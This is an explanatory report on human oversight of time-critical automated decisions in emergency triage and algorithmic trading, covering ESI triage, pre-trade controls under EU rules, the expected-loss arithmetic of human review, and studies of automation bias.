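# Human oversight and ethics of time-critical automated decisions in emergency medicine and trading

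## What time-critical automated decisions are and how people oversee them

A time-critical decision is one that loses much of its value, or does harm, if it waits for ordinary human review. Many such decisions arise in emergency departments, ambulance services and financial markets. Computers now make some of them and influence many others, for instance by suggesting an answer or raising an alarm. Human oversight is everything people do to keep these systems within bounds: setting limits, watching the systems, stepping in and checking the results.

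In an emergency department, a triage nurse decides which patients see a doctor first. The nurse has three to five minutes to combine the patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history, according to Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 nurses in Shanghai for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* reports a measured average of 1.41 minutes, compared with 2.6 to 5.9 minutes in earlier studies. Nurses are also often interrupted during triage. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and found interruptions in 57% of them. In some hospitals, software now proposes an urgency level, which the nurse accepts or changes.

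A trading program receives a price change, computes a response in a few microseconds (millionths of a second) and sends an order. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) puts the time between sending an order and seeing its result in the exchange's data at about 29 microseconds. More than 30,000 such round trips fit into one second, roughly the time a person needs to read a single order. The exchange's own computers are even faster. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) analyzed more than a year of data from the futures exchange CME and found that its matching engine, the system that pairs buyers with sellers, often processes consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other.

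A nurse can look at the software's suggestion for every patient, but the people who run trading programs can't look at every order, so they have to make most of their decisions beforehand.

### Triage and its scales

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Hospitals rely on it whenever patients arrive faster than beds and staff become free, and many of them use a five-level scale. The commonest in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of US emergency departments. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. The nurse works through four questions in order:

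1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? Someone without a pulse, or in severe respiratory distress, goes to level 1 and the nurse asks nothing further.
2. Is the situation high-risk? Chest pain that may signal a heart attack, new confusion, or severe pain or distress leads to level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Several different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.
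4. Do the vital signs point to a danger that the nurse has missed? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider and perhaps raise the level.

The lower three levels therefore rank stable patients by how much work their care will take. ESI also sets no waiting times, whereas the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales set a maximum wait for a doctor at each level. The Emergency Nurses Association wants the level to reflect only the patient's condition. It says that pressure from colleagues to downgrade patients because the department is full is dangerous "but not uncommon".

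Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, which delays care. Overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent than warranted, which can take a bed or a team from somebody who needs it more. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, estimated both from the records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California. They compared the nurse's rating with the care each patient then received. A level 3 patient who went on to need a breathing tube and ventilator counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as overtriaged. By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%, and triage identified only 66% of the critically ill. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

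Such figures depend heavily on how accuracy is measured. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged ESI by whether patients ended up in a critical care unit, and found 65.5% overtriage among 145 people with chest pain or breathlessness. But a nurse who prioritizes a patient with chest pain has not necessarily made a mistake if the tests come back normal. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a Swiss study, cites error rates of roughly 15% to 33% worldwide and notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure triage accuracy. This also makes it hard to assess any claim that software triages better than nurses.

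### Orders, order books and trading programs

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a quantity of an asset, such as shares, often with a limit on the price. The exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book, which lists the prices buyers will pay and sellers will accept. Electronic exchanges generally process each order as soon as it arrives. Orders with the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first.

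A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread, the gap between its two prices. Suppose it bids $10.00 for a share and offers it at $10.02, and news then lifts the share's value to $10.10. The $10.02 offer is now stale. The market maker's program tries to cancel it while other firms' programs try to buy, and whoever reaches the exchange first wins. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, compares this race to a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm pays for speed to avoid losing money to faster ones, and investors bear the cost through wider spreads.

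Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using messages that include the losers' failed attempts. They found about one race a minute in each stock of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed there. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. The data contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, or about 51 million a day, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

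In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. In high-frequency trading, a kind of algorithmic trading, firms send and cancel very many orders and compete on tiny differences in speed. Aldridge writes that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Union's securities regulator, applies the term "algorithmic trading" even where a trader must authorise each order, because the computer has already set part of it. The term does not cover a program that only points out an opportunity and leaves the order to a person. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception today. It also reports that some firms use deep learning and generative AI to produce signals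 on which older trading software then acts, often with no human intervention.

### Human in the loop and human on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match a human in the loop to medium and high risk, and a human on the loop to low risk. They concede that review can delay urgent decisions, such as those in emergency medicine.

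Sorting decisions by risk alone doesn't work well for trading. The risk is high because a wrong order can disturb an entire market, but no person can approve orders that follow one another within microseconds, so firms put people on the loop instead. One transaction can also involve both forms of oversight. A trader may approve a large order, which a program then splits into many small ones and sends out over time. The trader is in the loop for the large order and, at best, on the loop for the small ones.

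Approval is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough, or to miss something because the system did not flag it.

Some decisions take seconds, long enough for a person to act but not to consult anyone. After a disaster, paramedics sort casualties at the scene, and *Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics* calculated an average of around 25 seconds per patient from a trial with dummies. Trading decisions can be much faster. The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of speed, but that delay is too short for a human supervisor to react.

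| Time available | Decision | Feasible oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 microseconds | Whether to cancel a stale offer or trade against one (Aquilina and colleagues) | Tests and limits before use, an automatic check on each order, later review |
| About 30 microseconds | Whether to send another order after seeing the result of the last (*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*) | The same, with an automatic cap on the number of messages |
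| 350 microseconds | When an incoming order may enter the IEX order book (Aldridge) | People choose the delay in advance and leave individual orders alone |
| A few seconds | Whether to release an order that has set off a warning (ESMA) | Human in the loop: the trader confirms or withdraws it |
| About 25 seconds | Which disaster casualty needs treatment first (*Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics*) | A paramedic applies a rule learned in training, and colleagues can re-sort later |
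| Seconds to minutes | Whether to shut down a faulty trading program (ESMA) | Human on the loop: staff watch alerts and can cancel everything |
| 1–6 minutes | How urgent an emergency patient is (*Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*) | Human in the loop: the nurse accepts or changes the suggested level |

### Four moments of oversight

People can control an automated system before it goes into use, at each decision, during operation and afterwards. European trading rules, as ESMA explains them, cover all four stages, and emergency departments have comparable controls at each.

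A trading firm tests its algorithms before use and must show that its systems can process twice the peak volume of the previous six months. It must test again after any material change, and ESMA suggests treating the retraining of a machine-learning component as one. Firms must also watch for small adjustments that together amount to an untested material change. A hospital does comparable work when it picks a triage scale and trains its nurses. The heart rate cutoff of 100 in the ESI questions, for example, was set long before any particular patient arrived.

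When a decision is made, automatic checks in trading serve the same purpose as a nurse's judgment in triage. A pre-trade control examines an order before it reaches the market. A hard block stops any order that exceeds its limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block gives a warning that the trader can dismiss, preferably by re-entering the order's details rather than clicking reflexively. In triage, the nurse can override the system by rejecting or replacing its output.

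EU rules require a trading algorithm to be monitored while it runs by both the trader in charge of it and a risk-control function that does not report to that trader. If something goes wrong, they can use a kill function, which immediately cancels the firm's open orders and stops new ones. In the emergency waiting room, staff oversee triage decisions by reassessing patients. If a patient's condition changes before a doctor arrives, the nurse can change the ESI level and should record why.

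After use, trading firms assess their algorithms and controls once a year, and senior management must approve the result. Hospitals can audit their triage from patient records, as Sax and colleagues did. These reviews come too late to affect the patient or trade being reviewed, but they can change the thresholds and training that govern later decisions. When a decision allows less time, people have to do more of the oversight before and after the system is used.

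### How the two fields differ

Markets generate far more events to oversee than emergency departments do. The United States had more than 143 million emergency department visits in 2018. Its consolidated audit trail, the database regulators use to reconstruct trading, took in 154 trillion market events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022, according to a Securities and Exchange Commission order in the Federal Register (2026). That is about a million events for every emergency visit. Not every event is a separate decision, but the difference in volume explains why a hospital can have clinicians reread a sample of its triage records, while market supervisors need software even to find the cases worth reading.

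Errors also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A firm can cancel an order that has not yet traded. Once it has traded, the firm can usually reverse its position by trading the other way, at a loss that may be small or ruinous. A nurse can correct a triage level while the patient is waiting and stable, but nobody can reverse a death or brain damage. The important measure is the time to harm, which is the time between a wrong automated decision and irreversible damage. It can be hours for a patient at the wrong triage level, and much less for a program that repeats a faulty order thousands of times.

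A trading firm that makes a mistake is generally the first to lose money from it, although other investors may also lose if the error moves prices. Some costs of fast trading are spread so thinly that few people notice them. Aquilina and colleagues valued the average race between fast traders at about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move) and the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. In triage, the harm from an error falls mainly on the patient, who had no part in choosing the scale or the software. That harm is also unevenly distributed among patients. Black patients accounted for 15.1% of the visits that Sax and colleagues studied, but 18.2% of the undertriaged visits and 18.0% of the overtriaged ones. These shares are not adjusted for age or illness.

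Doing nothing has consequences in both fields, and they are usually worse in medicine. A trading firm that stops its program gives up profit. If it leaves old orders in the book, faster firms will trade against them, so a kill function has to cancel existing orders as well as block new ones. When many market makers withdraw together, investors may find nobody to trade with at a reasonable price. An emergency department cannot withdraw. If nobody sorts the patients, they will probably be seen in order of arrival, and the sickest may be seen last.

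## When a person can step in before harm is done

To prevent harm from an automated decision, the person overseeing it must detect that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act, all before harm is done. Otherwise the person can only limit further damage or learn from what happened.

Suppose triage software rates a patient with a serious infection as less urgent than she is, and a busy nurse accepts the rating. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) Without treatment, the infection will permanently damage her kidneys in 60 minutes. Staff reassess waiting patients every 30 minutes, so they could take 30 minutes to detect the problem. A nurse then needs 3 minutes to examine her, 1 minute to decide to raise her priority and 10 minutes to get treatment started. Treatment therefore starts within 44 minutes, soon enough to prevent the damage. If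 staff reassess patients only once an hour, it can take 74 minutes, which is too late even though the nurse works just as fast.

Suppose a faulty trading program loses $10,000 a second and the firm running it can survive a loss of $1 million. The firm then has 100 seconds to stop the program. An alert appears after 5 seconds, and the trader takes 20 seconds to understand it, 10 to decide and 2 to use the kill function. The program stops after 37 seconds, and the firm loses $370,000. If the trader first spends three minutes on the phone to an engineer, the firm loses about $2.2 million. So a trader may be able to stop a program in time, even though its individual orders are too fast to review.

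*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for human review of AI systems that write and test software, draws a practical rule from this. If a competent reviewer needs more time than the decision allows, the action should be subject to limits set in advance rather than held for approval. The paper suggests comparing the median review time with the time available. The median can mislead, though, because half of all reviews take longer, and those are probably the hard cases where a person is most useful.

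Detection can also fail completely. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue unless its designers gave it a way to alert a person.

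### When review reduces harm

A reviewer who is fast enough to step in can still make matters worse by overturning correct decisions or delaying urgent ones. Let p be the machine's error rate, c the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and f the chance that the reviewer overrides a correct decision. Each wrong decision causes a loss L, each unit of delay adds a loss k, and a review takes time t.

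Without review, the expected loss per decision is pL. With review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer misses, p(1 − c), plus those the reviewer introduces, (1 − p)f. The expected loss becomes L[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f] + kt. Review pays when this is smaller than pL, that is, when

L[pc − (1 − p)f] > kt

This assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also finds the right answer, and that all wrong decisions cost the same.

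Suppose a machine is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but overrides 3% of its correct outputs (p = 0.05, c = 0.5, f = 0.03). In 1,000 decisions, the machine makes 50 errors. The reviewer removes 25 of them and adds 28.5, which leaves 53.5. The left side of the inequality is −0.0035L, so review increases the expected loss even if the delay adds nothing to it. If the reviewer overrides only 1% of correct outputs, the added errors fall to 9.5 and the total to 34.5. Review then reduces the expected loss as long as the delay adds less than 0.0155L per decision.

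*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves nearly the same condition for software that reads financial documents: review is worthwhile only if the machine's error rate exceeds the error rate after review plus the cost of review divided by L. It treats the error rate after review as a single number and leaves reviewers' own mistakes and waiting time as extensions. These two matter most in time-critical decisions, so the formula above includes f and kt separately.

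If delay does no harm, the condition reduces to c/f > (1 − p)/p. The reviewer must then be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one if the machine errs 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it errs 1% of the time. More accurate machines are therefore harder to review usefully, because nearly every output the reviewer might reject is correct.

Unequal losses can change the result. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) assigns separate losses to false alarms and missed cases. In the example with f = 0.03, if delay causes no loss, review becomes worthwhile once the loss from a machine error is more than 1.14 times the loss from an error the reviewer introduces. This could easily happen in triage if the nurse mostly overrides the software to raise a patient's priority, since giving a bed to someone who could have waited usually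 does less harm than leaving someone with a heart attack in the waiting room.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) models a clinician who follows the AI with a fixed probability, whether or not it is right. The joint error rate is then a weighted average of the AI's error rate and the clinician's own, so it cannot be lower than the lower of the two. A reviewer can get below that only by overriding wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Tajima also estimates that AI would need to be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses use it on complex tasks. But this estimate relies on data from laypeople who predicted the outcomes of speed dates, so it is not a sound basis for a clinical standard.

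### How many reviewers it takes

Reviewers can also run out of time. If a system raises 600 alerts an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, every hour of alerts creates five hours of work. Five reviewers could keep up only if they were never idle, but alerts arrive at uneven intervals, so the reviewers will sometimes have nothing to do. They can't make up that time later, so they fall behind when the next cluster of alerts arrives and have no spare capacity to clear the queue.

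Standard queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the spare capacity needed. If alerts arrive at random and review times average 30 seconds but vary widely, an alert waits about 18 seconds on average with six reviewers and about 5 seconds with seven. This wait uses up part of the time available to prevent harm. If alerts rise by a fifth, to 720 an hour, with five reviewers on duty, 120 alerts are waiting after an hour, and a new one waits 12 minutes for a 30-second review. Emergencies and market shocks produce such surges. Reviewers may respond by spending less time on each alert, which probably lowers c. People who see too many false alarms also start to dismiss real ones (alert fatigue).

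### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

Experiments with clinicians give some idea of c and f. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors then saw recommended doses, which were presented as an AI's but written by the researchers. The doses were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two. Asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. They would have stopped 92% of the unsafe doses or referred them to a senior colleague, but a second opinion takes time.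 The doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had planned about seven minutes per patient.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short written cases to each of 59 nurses and 9 doctors. Every case came with AI advice, which was wrong in 11 of them. The participants trusted the wrong advice less than the correct advice, but rejected only 50% of it. They also rejected 16.5% of the correct advice.

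The table applies these rates to 1,000 decisions by a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, and so makes 50 errors without review.

| Reviewer | c | f | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review | Machine error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.50 | 0.03 | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 | 5.7% |
| Worked example, fewer wrong overrides | 0.50 | 0.01 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 | 2.0% |
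| Choudhury and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.165 | 25 | 156.5 | 181.5 | 24.8% |
| Festor and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.29 | 41.5 | 275.5 | 284 | 25.9% |

The last two rows almost certainly overstate the damage. The AI was wrong in a third of the cases in one experiment and half in the other, and people who see that many errors have good reason to distrust it. Nobody knows the ideal doses for sepsis, so a doctor who rejects a safe recommendation may choose an equally good dose instead. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. But even if the true f is five times lower, it matters about as much as c, so a hospital that counts only the errors its staff catch cannot tell whether review is helping.

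*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials in which doctors worked with a chatbot, and notes that doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. In one trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care tasks than doctors without it, but also took longer.

When an AI is usually right, a reviewer has few errors to catch and many correct answers to reject by mistake. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, the researchers recorded harm from a pathologist adopting the AI's error. Such cases were rare mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. A reviewer of this AI would have to be about 43 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one before review prevented more errors than it caused.

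### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the best-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

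More recent experiments mostly find smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, far longer per patient than a triage nurse has.

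A person who agrees with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which only some doctors could see the diagnoses an AI proposed. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they saw its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the errors probably came from cases that misled both doctors and the AI, and a reviewer is least likely to catch those errors.

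Less experienced people tend to be more easily misled by wrong AI advice. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. On balance, people can gain from AI advice even though it sometimes misleads them, but that does not establish whether a human reviewer improves on the machine's own decisions.

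### Time pressure and long monitoring

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on automation bias. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images, the experts had a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% tumor cells, a clinically important threshold, but their estimate with the AI was on the wrong side.

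This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though these averages are uncertain because there were so few cases. Across all images, the experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had less time, and this difference was statistically significant.

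With the countdown, the AI still reduced the average error, from 15.3 points without it to 12.2 with it. People in a hurry may therefore need the AI more while checking it less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases, so a 10-second countdown is only a partial model of it.

Watching a machine for hours creates the opposite problem, because the person has plenty of time and nothing to do. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, was watching a television show on her phone. According to EDPS, US investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to ensure she paid attention.

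There is little evidence from hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found few that discussed the loss of skills or the difficulty of taking over from a machine after a long period of inactivity, and no systematic tests that followed clinicians forward in time. Short experiments with 20 images or six patients cannot show how clinicians perform hours into a quiet shift.

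The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such a role is hard to perform. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with those that were too difficult for the machine. Because the machine handles everything else, the operator gets little practice and gradually loses the skill needed to take over. Since the firm installed the machine because it does the job better, the operator has no reliable way to check it in real time and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", in a passage that the EDPS quotes.

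Bainbridge's argument implies that a catch rate c measured on ordinary errors may overstate how often people catch serious ones. A trader who has supervised a stable program for a year may handle routine faults well, but a serious fault may come in a market that neither the trader nor the program has seen before. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends that reviewers regularly do the task without the machine, and that their employers measure how many planted errors they find.

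### Oversight in name only

Some researchers conclude that much human oversight is only nominal. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to judge independently. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* uses an older term, "quasi-automation", for people rubber-stamping a machine's decisions.

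EDPS gives examples from public administration. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisors could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia, welfare agency staff were supposed to check debt notices generated by a program called Robodebt, but they had targets that rewarded volume. Neither kind of decision had to be made within minutes, so extra time does not guarantee real oversight if an organization does not want its staff to disagree with the machine.

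A related criticism is that a person may have too little influence. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the term "trivial monitoring" for cases where a person can stop a machine but cannot otherwise affect its result. A trader whose only tool is a kill function fits this description, but in the earlier example that trader prevented most of the loss. A kill function would be much less useful in an emergency department, which cannot stop sorting patients.

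Approval rates alone cannot show whether oversight is nominal. If reviewers approve 99% of outputs, the machine may be very good or the reviewers may not be looking. Planting errors can distinguish the two, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends it, as do Kasneci and Kasneci. An organization would also have to plant correct outputs that look suspicious, or it would learn how often reviewers catch errors (c) but not how often they reject correct outputs (f).

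### Training, interfaces and selective review

Defenders of human oversight reply that organizations can improve it. Of the proposed improvements, training has the weakest evidence. All 44 doctors in the 2025 ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it was not enough to prevent this drop.

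Changes to the interface have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with both its accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light with a score for each recommendation. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Doctors who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the scores for the recommendations, so the method depends on those models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. People can read a traffic light in a moment, so it is one of the few remedies that could suit decisions made in seconds.

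Explanations have worked less well. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors in their study, who looked at the AI's explanations no more often when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. EDPS also cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations made their choices less accurate.

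*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Reviewers could instead write down their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, but working through every case themselves would increase t and the number of reviewers required. A triage nurse with three minutes may be able to do this, but a trader facing an alert about a runaway program cannot.

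Reviewing only the doubtful cases makes the most difference. If the earlier machine, with 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, can flag 100 doubtful cases that contain 30 of those errors, the error rate among the flagged cases is 30%. A reviewer with c = 0.5 and f = 0.03, who did harm by reviewing everything, now catches 15 errors and adds about 2, so the total falls from 50 to about 37. The other 900 decisions go ahead without delay. Reviewing only a tenth of the 600 hourly alerts would take up half of one person's time.

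*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that when people can review only a fixed number of cases, the best policy is to send them the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review then brings less benefit than the one before. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes how to find the highest accuracy possible for any given review capacity.

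These results depend on the machine flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, and there is little evidence yet from real emergencies. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested a second model that withholds doubtful AI triage predictions from clinicians, but it used past patient records and simulated the clinicians' responses. Selective review also misses errors in cases the machine does not flag. In the example, these account for 20 of its 50 errors, and no one sees them before they take effect. Staff have to check a random sample of unflagged cases afterwards to find out how common such errors are.

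## Limits on trading orders set in advance

Because people cannot review individual orders at trading speed, much depends on pre-trade controls and on the limits that people choose for them.

### Five checks on one order

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms that trade with algorithms to have five pre-trade controls. Suppose a firm wants its program to buy 10,000 shares at €20 each, an order worth €200,000. The limits in the table are examples, since each firm chooses its own.

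| Control | What it compares | What happens on a breach | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price with a permitted range, here €19 to €21 | The system blocks or cancels the order | 100,000 shares instead of 10,000, at the right price |
| Maximum value | Price times quantity with €5 million | The order does not enter the order book | 1 million shares at €0.50, worth only €500,000 |
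| Maximum volume | The number of shares with 200,000 | The order does not enter the order book | 5,000 shares at €1,500, worth €7.5 million |
| Message limit | The number of new, changed and cancelled orders with 100 a second | The system sends no more messages | One enormous order |
| Limit on repeated execution | The number of times a strategy has run with 50 | The system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on | Faulty orders in the first 50 runs, worth €10 million in this example |

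The value and volume limits each catch orders that the other misses. The order for a million cheap shares exceeds the volume limit, and the order for 5,000 expensive shares exceeds the value limit. But an order for 100,000 shares instead of 10,000 passes all five checks, and so does a buy order that should have been a sell order. This is because the checks compare an order with fixed limits and contain no information about what the trader intended.

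The regulation also requires limits based on the firm's capital and tolerance for risk, and requires firms to block traders from instruments they lack permission to trade. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires exchanges to have their own price collars and limits on value and volume. ESMA tells firms not to rely on the exchanges' controls alone. An exchange sees only the orders that reach it, and it doesn't know how much each firm can afford to lose.

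### Hard and soft blocks

EU firms must have hard blocks, which the trader cannot dismiss. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds, which warn traders before an order reaches the hard limit. In the example above, a soft block at €1 million would flag the mistaken €2 million order for 100,000 shares.

ESMA expects a firm's trading, risk management and compliance departments to set the hard limits together and document how they did so. Traders know what the business needs, risk managers know what the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know what the law requires. A trader may not override a hard block, even with somebody else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly. A trader also may not split a blocked order into smaller ones to get around the limit. ESMA would like risk management and compliance to help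 set soft blocks too, but a firm may let a trading desk or individual traders set the thresholds if it trains them.

A hard block is one the trader can't dismiss, so it works even if the trader notices nothing wrong. A block that can be dismissed relies on the judgment of the person who made the mistake. Because that person usually believes the order is correct, the chance of catching the error is probably low.

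Under the European Commission's regulation, a firm may release an order stopped by a hard block only in exceptional circumstances and for one specific trade. The risk management department must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it, so the trader can't make the decision alone.

### Large orders sent in slices

Trading programs often split a large order, the parent order, into many smaller child orders. Suppose a trader enters an order for €100 million by mistake, and the program splits it into 200 orders of €500,000. If a limit of €5 million per order applies only to the child orders, all 200 pass. Applying the same limit to the parent order would stop it before the program sent anything.

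ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the cumulative total, because an error can get past the first two checks. Suppose a €4 million parent order is within the limit and calls for eight child orders, but the program loses count and keeps sending them. The parent order and every child order pass their own checks, so the firm can catch the excess ninth order only by keeping a running total.

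In May 2021, systems at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London subsidiary, began sending about 600 orders a second in a single share, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The exchange noticed the problem before the bank did. Staff stopped the program after 1,066,493 child orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a check that another of its systems already performed, and a software bug had also switched off the check for duplicate orders, so the bank's risk staff got no alert.

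### Choosing and testing the limits

ESMA expects firms to justify their limits with quantitative data. A sensible limit depends on the type of trading, the exchange, the firm's risk tolerance and how easily other investors can absorb an order. A €5 million limit may suit the shares of a large company but offer no protection for those of a small company that trade €1 million a day. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings and advice from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, also suggests comparing an order with the average daily volume in the same security.

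Firms must test their controls before use, after any major change to the software that runs them, and after an incident or market change that casts doubt on them. ESMA also considers it good practice to test after every recalibration, since small changes add up. For example, ten successive increases of 5% raise a limit by 63%. A firm can guard against this by comparing each new setting with the last one it fully tested, rather than the previous one.

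ESMA also wants firms to count how often each limit is triggered. A limit that never stops an order may be too loose to matter, while a soft block that goes off every few minutes is probably too tight and likely to cause alert fatigue.

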